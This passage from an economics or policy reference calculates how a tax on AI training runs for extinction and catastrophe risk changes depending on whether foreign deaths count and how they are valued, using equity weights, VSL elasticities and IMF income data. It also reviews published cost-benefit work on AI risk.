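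OMB allowed agencies to use income weights in the 2023 version of Circular A-4, with US median income as the reference. Agencies could present a weighted analysis as their main result or as a check on an unweighted one, but they had to weight all costs and benefits in the same way. OMB gave no specific instructions for weighting effects on people outside the United States. In August 2024, Prest and colleagues wrote that the US government had never used such weights in a cost-benefit analysis. In January 2025, President Trump ordered OMB to revoke the 2023 circular and restore the 2003 version, under which agencies describe the effects on different income groups separately.

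Prest and colleagues report that the German government uses equity weights in its official carbon values, with German income as the reference. Germany's environment agency, the Umweltbundesamt, publishes these values. The weights have roughly as large an effect as Prest and colleagues find for the United States. The British government also allows equity weights in cost-benefit analysis.

OMB's requirement to weight everything would matter for an AI tax that subtracted the gains foreigners receive without paying for them. Suppose that a training run causes one expected death in a country with a tenth of US income, where the income-adjusted value is $1 million, and also gives people there a free service worth $3 million to them. With US income as the reference and η at 1, the harm counts as $10 million and the gain as $30 million, so the developer should receive a $20 million subsidy. If the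 government instead used the US VSL of $10 million for the death and did not weight the gain, it would charge the developer $7 million. Equity weights and a uniform VSL are therefore interchangeable only if the tax counts deaths alone.

### Whether redistribution belongs in transfers

Many economists think regulations should maximize total wealth and leave redistribution to taxes and benefits. Shimberg traces the argument to Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell, who held that an income tax redistributes better than legal rules do. An income tax can target poor people directly, while a safety rule helps whoever happens to be in danger.

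The objection has some force for AI. In the earlier example, canceling a run would cost the developer $5 million and spare poorer people a risk they would pay $1 million to avoid. With a weight of 10, their safety counts as $10 million, which is enough to justify canceling the run. But if the developer gave those people $5 million in cash instead, the same weight would make the gift worth $50 million, so anyone who accepts the weight should prefer the gift.

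The reply is that nobody will make the gift. If the choice is between canceling the run and letting it go ahead without payment, canceling is better under the same weights. Shimberg quotes the IPCC's judgment that full compensation for climate deaths is unlikely, partly because no world tax authority exists to reduce inequality between countries. Countries agreed in 2022 to create a UN fund for climate losses, but contributions are voluntary, and Shimberg expects it to cover at best a tiny fraction of full compensation.

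Even within a country, taxes and benefits are a poor way to compensate people for a risk of death. Shimberg cites the law professor Richard Revesz, who points out that the tax system mostly responds to gains and losses that have already happened, but a payment for extinction risk would have to reach people before the catastrophe.

A government that uses weights for AI still has to explain why it doesn't use them elsewhere. Anthoff and Tol call equity weights an all-or-nothing choice, because using them for only some policies makes a government's decisions inconsistent. If a dollar is worth ten times as much to people with a tenth of US income, the United States should also spend far more on foreign aid. A legislature that wants developers to pay the same for every death without accepting that conclusion would do better to justify a uniform VSL by the developer's responsibility for the danger.

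## How far each choice moves the charge

For the risk of extinction, an American catastrophe tax could vary by a factor of 24 depending on whose deaths it covers and how it values them. The charges below are this reference's own calculations for a training run that adds one in a million to the probability of extinction. They assume a VSL of $10 million for an American and populations of about 340 million for the United States and about 8.2 billion for the world.

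The run causes 340 expected deaths in the United States, so the domestic charge is 340 × $10 million, or $3.4 billion. It causes 8,200 expected deaths worldwide. If each of those deaths is valued at the US VSL, the global charge is $82 billion. Using lower values for deaths in poorer countries gives a charge between the two.

| Deaths counted | Value of a foreign death | Charge | Multiple of the domestic charge |
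|---|---|---|---|
| United States only | None | $3.4 billion | 1 |
| Worldwide | Elasticity 1, exchange rates | $13 billion | 3.9 |
| Worldwide | Elasticity 1.5, purchasing power | $15 billion | 4.5 |
| Worldwide | Elasticity 1, purchasing power | $23 billion | 6.8 |
| Worldwide | Elasticity 0.5, purchasing power | $40 billion | 12 |
| Worldwide | The US VSL | $82 billion | 24 |

At the Department of Transportation's VSL of $14.2 million, every charge would be 42 percent higher, but the multiples would stay the same.

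### What the multiples depend on

The multiple of 24 for the uniform charge comes from the US share of world population, and the multiples at an elasticity of 1 come from the US share of world income.

The IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026) puts the United States at 14.6 percent of world output in 2025 by purchasing power. Dividing $3.4 billion by 0.146 gives a global charge of $23.3 billion. At market exchange rates, Voronoi's *The World's 50 Largest Economies by GDP in 2026*, which uses IMF projections, puts US output at $31.8 trillion out of $123.6 trillion, or 25.7 percent. That share lowers the global charge to $13.2 billion.

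Moving from purchasing power to exchange rates therefore takes $10 billion off the charge, about three times the whole domestic charge.

For other elasticities, the calculation requires incomes for separate groups of countries. The table below uses the IMF's groups, with incomes adjusted for purchasing power. Each group's contribution is $3.4 billion multiplied by its population relative to the US population, and then by its relative income raised to the power of the elasticity.

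| Group | Share of world population | Income per person, as a share of the US level | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 4.3% | 100% | $3.4 billion | $3.4 billion | $3.4 billion |
| Other advanced economies | 9.6% | 76% | $6.6 billion | $5.8 billion | $5.0 billion |
| Emerging and middle-income economies | 66.1% | 25% | $26.1 billion | $13.0 billion | $6.5 billion |
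| Low-income developing countries | 20.0% | 7% | $4.1 billion | $1.0 billion | $0.3 billion |
| Total | 100% | | $40.2 billion | $23.3 billion | $15.2 billion |

The totals are approximate. The IMF data leave out a few countries, such as Cuba and North Korea, which is part of the reason the US share of population in the data is slightly above 340 million ÷ 8.2 billion. The group averages also combine countries with different incomes. China and India are both in the middle group, although average income is 33 percent of the US level in China and 13 percent in India. But dividing the world into 13 countries and regions instead of four groups barely changes the results, which become $39.9 billion at an elasticity of 0.5 and $15.5 billion at 1.5.

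Most of the difference between the columns comes from the middle group, which has two-thirds of the world's people. Its contribution falls from $26.1 billion to $6.5 billion as the elasticity rises, while the poorest group never adds more than $4.1 billion. Evidence about what people in China, India and Brazil would pay for safety therefore matters much more for an extinction charge than evidence about the poorest countries.

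At exchange rates, the poorest countries add almost nothing to the total. The World Bank's *Gross National Income for Low Income Countries* puts their combined income at $457 billion in 2024, or 0.4 percent of the IMF's $111.6 trillion figure for world output that year. With an elasticity of 1, the deaths of everyone in those countries would add about $54 million to the $13.2 billion charge, as much as the deaths of 5.4 million Americans. The World Bank's *Gross National Income for Lower Middle Income Countries* puts the combined income of the next group up, which includes India, at $7.9 trillion. The deaths of everyone in that group would add about $0.9 billion.

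If only Americans have standing and they care about a foreign death one-eighth as much as an American one, whatever the victim's income, the charge is $13.2 billion. Giving everyone full standing and adjusting for income at exchange rates leads to nearly the same charge. For a catastrophe confined to poor countries, the one-eighth weight would give the higher charge.

### A catastrophe that kills only people abroad

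Suppose a run adds one in a million to the probability of an attack that would kill ten million people abroad and nobody in the United States, which amounts to ten expected deaths. The domestic charge is zero, and the uniform global charge is $100 million wherever the victims live. If the value of each death is adjusted for income at purchasing power, the charge depends on the victims' incomes.

| Where the victims live | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 1.5 | US VSL |
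|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other advanced economies | $87 million | $76 million | $66 million | $100 million |
| Emerging and middle-income economies | $50 million | $25 million | $12 million | $100 million |
| Low-income developing countries | $26 million | $7 million | $2 million | $100 million |

Valuing every death at the US VSL, instead of scaling the VSL to income with an elasticity of 1, makes the global charge 3.5 times as large for extinction and 15 times as large for an attack on low-income countries. The increase is larger for the attack because there are no rich victims to raise the average income-scaled value. The choice of valuation therefore changes the global charge most for regional disasters in poor countries.

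These charges are small because the attack would kill far fewer people than extinction would. But a run could plausibly add much more to the probability of a limited attack. If it added one in 10,000, the run would cause 1,000 expected deaths. If the victims lived in low-income countries, the charge would be $10 billion at the US VSL, $660 million at an elasticity of 1, and still zero under a domestic count.

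For a run with both this attack risk and the original one-in-a-million extinction risk, the developer would owe $3.4 billion under a domestic count and $92 billion under a uniform global one. The global charge would be 27 times the domestic charge, up from 24 times. If the developer then found a cheap way to remove the attack risk while leaving the extinction risk unchanged, it would save $10 billion under the uniform global charge and nothing under the domestic charge.

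### The same run taxed by the United Kingdom

Counting foreign deaths raises the charge much more in a smaller country. The United Kingdom has about 70 million people. The IMF gives it 0.9 percent of world population and 2.2 percent of world output at purchasing power parity, so its average income is about 72 percent of the US level. With an elasticity of 1, this implies a VSL of $7.2 million, which may differ from the figure British officials use.

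The original run causes 70 expected deaths in the United Kingdom, so the domestic charge is about $500 million. Valuing every death worldwide at the British VSL raises the charge to $59 billion, 117 times as much. With income-adjusted values, the global charge is $500 million ÷ 0.022, or about $23 billion, which is 45 times the domestic charge.

The $23 billion is the same as the global charge for the United States with an elasticity of 1, because each country's deaths are valued at that country's own VSL, whichever government calculates the total. Uniform valuation gives each government a different charge, because each applies its own VSL to the whole world. The charge is $82 billion for the United States, $59 billion for the United Kingdom and $1.6 billion for Malawi, whose VSL is $190,000. Malawi would therefore charge less when valuing everyone in the world equally than the United States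 would when counting only American deaths.

The income-adjusted global charge is also the sum of every country's domestic charge. In the notation of the AI charge,

Δp × D_h × v_h + Δp × D_1 × v_1 + Δp × D_2 × v_2 + … = Δp × (D_h × v_h + D_1 × v_1 + D_2 × v_2 + …)

This holds for any elasticity if the global charge uses the same VSL for each country as that country uses for itself. Governments must also agree on the added probability and on how to convert currencies, and each person must count in exactly one country. An American living in London would count twice if the United States included its citizens abroad and the United Kingdom included all its residents.

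The income-adjusted charge can be seen as the total a developer would owe if every government could charge it for endangering that government's own people. The United States would charge $3.4 billion, the United Kingdom $0.5 billion, and all governments together about $23 billion. But a government can usually tax only training on its own territory. If every country adopted a domestic charge, a developer would owe $3.4 billion for a run in California or $0.5 billion for the same run in Britain, and no developer would owe the full $23 billion.

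The uniform charge of $82 billion is larger than the combined bill because it sets a higher value on each death in poorer countries than those countries would ask for.

### When the choice stops a run

A larger charge changes the amount of money the government collects, but it changes the risk only if the developer acts differently. Suppose that a run is worth $1 billion to its developer after every cost except the tax. The developer cancels it if the charge is more than $1 billion. The break-even added probability is

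$1 billion ÷ (people counted × average value of a death)

For the US domestic charge, this is $1 billion ÷ (340 million × $10 million), or about one in 3.4 million. The other break-even probabilities are:

- one in 13 million for the global charge with an elasticity of 1 at exchange rates
- one in 15 million with an elasticity of 1.5 at purchasing power
- one in 23 million with an elasticity of 1 at purchasing power
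- one in 40 million with an elasticity of 0.5 at purchasing power
- one in 82 million with the US VSL for everyone.

If a run adds a one-in-a-million risk of catastrophe, the developer owes at least $3.4 billion under every rule and cancels it, even if the government counts only American deaths. If the added risk is one in 100 million, the developer owes at most $820 million and goes ahead, even under the uniform global charge. The choice of rule affects whether the run goes ahead only when the added risk is between one in 82 million and one in 3.4 million.

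Within that range, the decision to count foreign deaths matters more for the riskier runs, and the value placed on those deaths matters more for the safer ones. At a risk of one in ten million, the domestic charge is $340 million and every global charge is above $1 billion, so counting foreign deaths stops the run whatever value the government puts on them. At one in 50 million, the uniform global charge is $1.6 billion and none of the others is more than $800 million, so only uniform valuation stops the run.

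For a run worth $10 billion, each break-even probability is ten times as high. The choice therefore matters for more dangerous runs, over a range that is proportionally just as wide.

The British domestic charge stops a $1 billion run only if the run adds more than about one in 500,000 to the risk of catastrophe. If each country counts only its own deaths, a run that adds one in a million would therefore be profitable in the United Kingdom but unprofitable in the United States. A difference like this could cause leakage.

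The charge can affect how carefully a developer carries out a run, even when the run would go ahead under every rule. For example, a $50 million safety test might halve the risk from a run that adds a one in 100 million chance of catastrophe. Under the domestic charge, the test would save the developer only $17 million in tax, so it would not be worth buying. It would save $116 million under the global charge with an elasticity of 1 at purchasing power, and $410 million under the global charge at the US VSL. The test would therefore be worth buying under either global charge, although neither would stop the run.

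### The factor of 24 and disagreement about the risk

Estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe vary by at least as much as the choice of rule changes the charge. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) collects estimates of the probability that advanced AI will cause human extinction. The AI researcher Yann LeCun puts it at 0 percent, Geoffrey Hinton and Paul Christiano at about 50 percent, and Eliezer Yudkowsky at almost 100 percent. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given figures of about 10 to 25 percent. In February 2025, forecasts on the prediction site Metaculus implied about 8 percent by 2100.

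Among people who take the risk seriously, counting global rather than American deaths changes the charge by a factor of 24, roughly as much as their disagreement about the probability does. Someone who puts the risk at 5 percent and values every death equally would set a slightly higher charge than someone who is almost certain of extinction but counts only Americans. A probability of zero gives a charge of zero under any rule.

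These are estimates of the total risk from AI, however, and the tax depends on how much risk one run adds, which requires an assumption about how many runs share the total. For example, if 1,000 runs share a 10 percent risk equally, each adds a risk of one in 10,000, and the domestic charge on each is $340 billion. If each run is worth $1 billion, the domestic charge exceeds that value when the total risk is above about 0.03 percent, and the uniform global charge exceeds it above about 0.001 percent. The choice of rule would therefore affect whether these runs go ahead only if the estimate used was between those two figures. Apart from LeCun's, most of the published estimates are far higher.

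The result changes if AI is worth more in total. With 100,000 runs of the same value, developers would have $100 trillion at stake, about four-fifths of the IMF's projection for world output in 2026. The choice of rule would then matter for total risks between 0.12 and 2.9 percent. A government that put the total risk at 1 percent would allow the runs under a domestic charge but stop them under a uniform global one, while a government that put it at 10 percent would stop them under either.

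The VSL is a poor guide to totals this large. At a VSL of $10 million, avoiding a 10 percent risk of death is worth $1 million to each American, which is more than most could pay. This problem doesn't affect the charge on one run if that run adds only a small risk, but it does affect the combined charges on all the runs.

Whether to count foreign deaths matters even though the probability of extinction is uncertain. Leaving them out always lowers a charge on expected deaths from extinction, by a factor the government already knows, and more research on AI would not correct this. A mistake in the risk estimate could easily have a larger effect, but it could be in either direction, and better evidence could correct it.

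### What published work on AI risk counts

In the best-known cost-benefit case for preventing AI catastrophe, Shulman and Thornley count domestic deaths. They wanted an argument that a democratic government could accept even if its citizens cared nothing for future generations. They start from the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates of the risks over the next century: 10 percent for AI, 3 percent for engineered pandemics and 5 percent for nuclear war. Together these imply a 17 percent risk of global catastrophe over the century, or about 1.85 percent over a decade if the risk is constant. An American alive today then has about a 1 percent chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

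They recommend a set of measures that they expect to cost less than $400 billion over the decade. Their itemized total is about $320 billion, of which some $300 billion is for preventing pandemics and at most $10 billion is for AI safety and governance. They assume that the whole set would cut the risk of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. The benefit then follows in three steps:

- The measures save 181,500 American lives on average.
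- At $7 million each, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range in 2021, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
- Discounting by 7 percent a year for ten years reduces this to $646 billion.

With deliberately cautious assumptions, Shulman and Thornley get a benefit 1.6 times the cost. With a 0.5 percentage point cut in risk, a value of $11.8 million per statistical life and a 3 percent discount rate, they get a benefit of about $8 trillion, 20 times the cost. The weakest number is the cut in risk, which they support with a thought experiment instead of data. They ask the reader to imagine many worlds that fit the evidence about our own, and they judge that the measures would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least one in 1,000 of them.

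Shulman and Thornley mention foreign lives only as an additional reason to act. They say in a note that saving foreigners is morally important and that the Biden administration already counted foreign damage in the social cost of carbon. Their cautious calculation of a $646 billion benefit leaves out foreign lives. Adding them raises the benefit to $4.4 trillion if the value of a life is scaled to income at purchasing power with an elasticity of 1, or to $17.8 trillion if every life is valued at $7 million. The benefit would then be 11 or 44 times the cost instead of 1.6 times.

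Shulman and Thornley's measures pass the test under all three counts, so the choice does not change the decision. It would change the decision for a more expensive program they describe, which would cost $1 trillion for the same 0.1-point cut. On their cautious figures, that is too much for the United States alone. They suggest that a group of countries could share the cost. A US government that counted foreign lives would find the program worthwhile even if it paid the full cost itself.

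The choice also determines how effective the original $400 billion set of measures must be to justify its cost. It must cut the risk by at least 0.062 percentage points under a domestic count, but by only 0.002 points if foreign lives count equally. A skeptic who thought the measures 20 times less effective than Shulman and Thornley assume would therefore reject them under a domestic count and accept them under a global one.

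Economic models of AI risk often avoid the question of whose deaths count by describing a single representative person. Jones (2025), in *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.’s existential risk?*, asks what share of income a society should spend on safety. In the model, the representative person both pays for safety and bears the risk. The model includes no foreigners and uses the American value of life for everyone.

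The share of income worth spending to reduce the risk is the product of three numbers. The first is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. The second is the size of the risk. The third is the value of a person's remaining life divided by a year's consumption, which is $10 million ÷ $56,000, or about 180. Jones uses 0.01 for the first and 1 percent for the second, which gives 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or about 1.8 percent of income.

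The full model gives much higher figures. In the main case, the risk of extinction is 1 percent, it arrives after ten years, and spending can remove at most half of it. The best level of spending is then 15.8 percent of GDP a year, or 8.3 percent if a life is valued at $5 million. The average over 10 million simulations with varied assumptions is 8.1 percent, which seems to be the source of the figure in Andrew Leigh's lecture. In a third of the simulations, the best level is zero, usually because the risk is low and spending does little to reduce it. All these results exclude the value of future generations.

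The 15.8 percent is hard to reconcile with the model's assumptions. In the main case, spending a year's GDP would remove half of the avoidable risk, or a quarter of a percentage point. At $10 million per life, that is worth $25,000 per person, but a year's GDP is about $85,000 per person. Even the first dollars, which are the most effective, would each buy less than a dollar's worth of safety. The January 2025 version appears to set ten years of spending against only one year's lost consumption. These percentages are therefore weak evidence about how much to spend, but the problem does not affect the comparison between countries, which depends only on the ratio of 180.

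With an elasticity of 1, that ratio is the same in every country. Avoiding a one-in-a-million risk is then worth 0.018 percent of a year's consumption, which is $10 to an American and $1 to someone in a country with a tenth of US income. A model that reports only the percentage gives the same figure for both people, but the tax is calculated in dollars, so the poorer person's risk adds a tenth as much to it.

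The share varies at other elasticities. The poorer country's ratio would be about 560 at an elasticity of 0.5 and about 56 at 1.5.

The equal shares also depend on everybody paying for their own safety. If the United States alone pays to remove the one-in-a-million risk, the protection is worth $10 per American if only American deaths count, $69 if foreign deaths also count at income-adjusted values, and $241 if they count at the US VSL. Jones ends by asking whether governments should tax GPUs, the chips used to train AI models, and spend the revenue on safety research. A model with one typical person gives a percentage of income that could help set the research budget, but setting the tax rate would still require deciding how much foreign deaths count.
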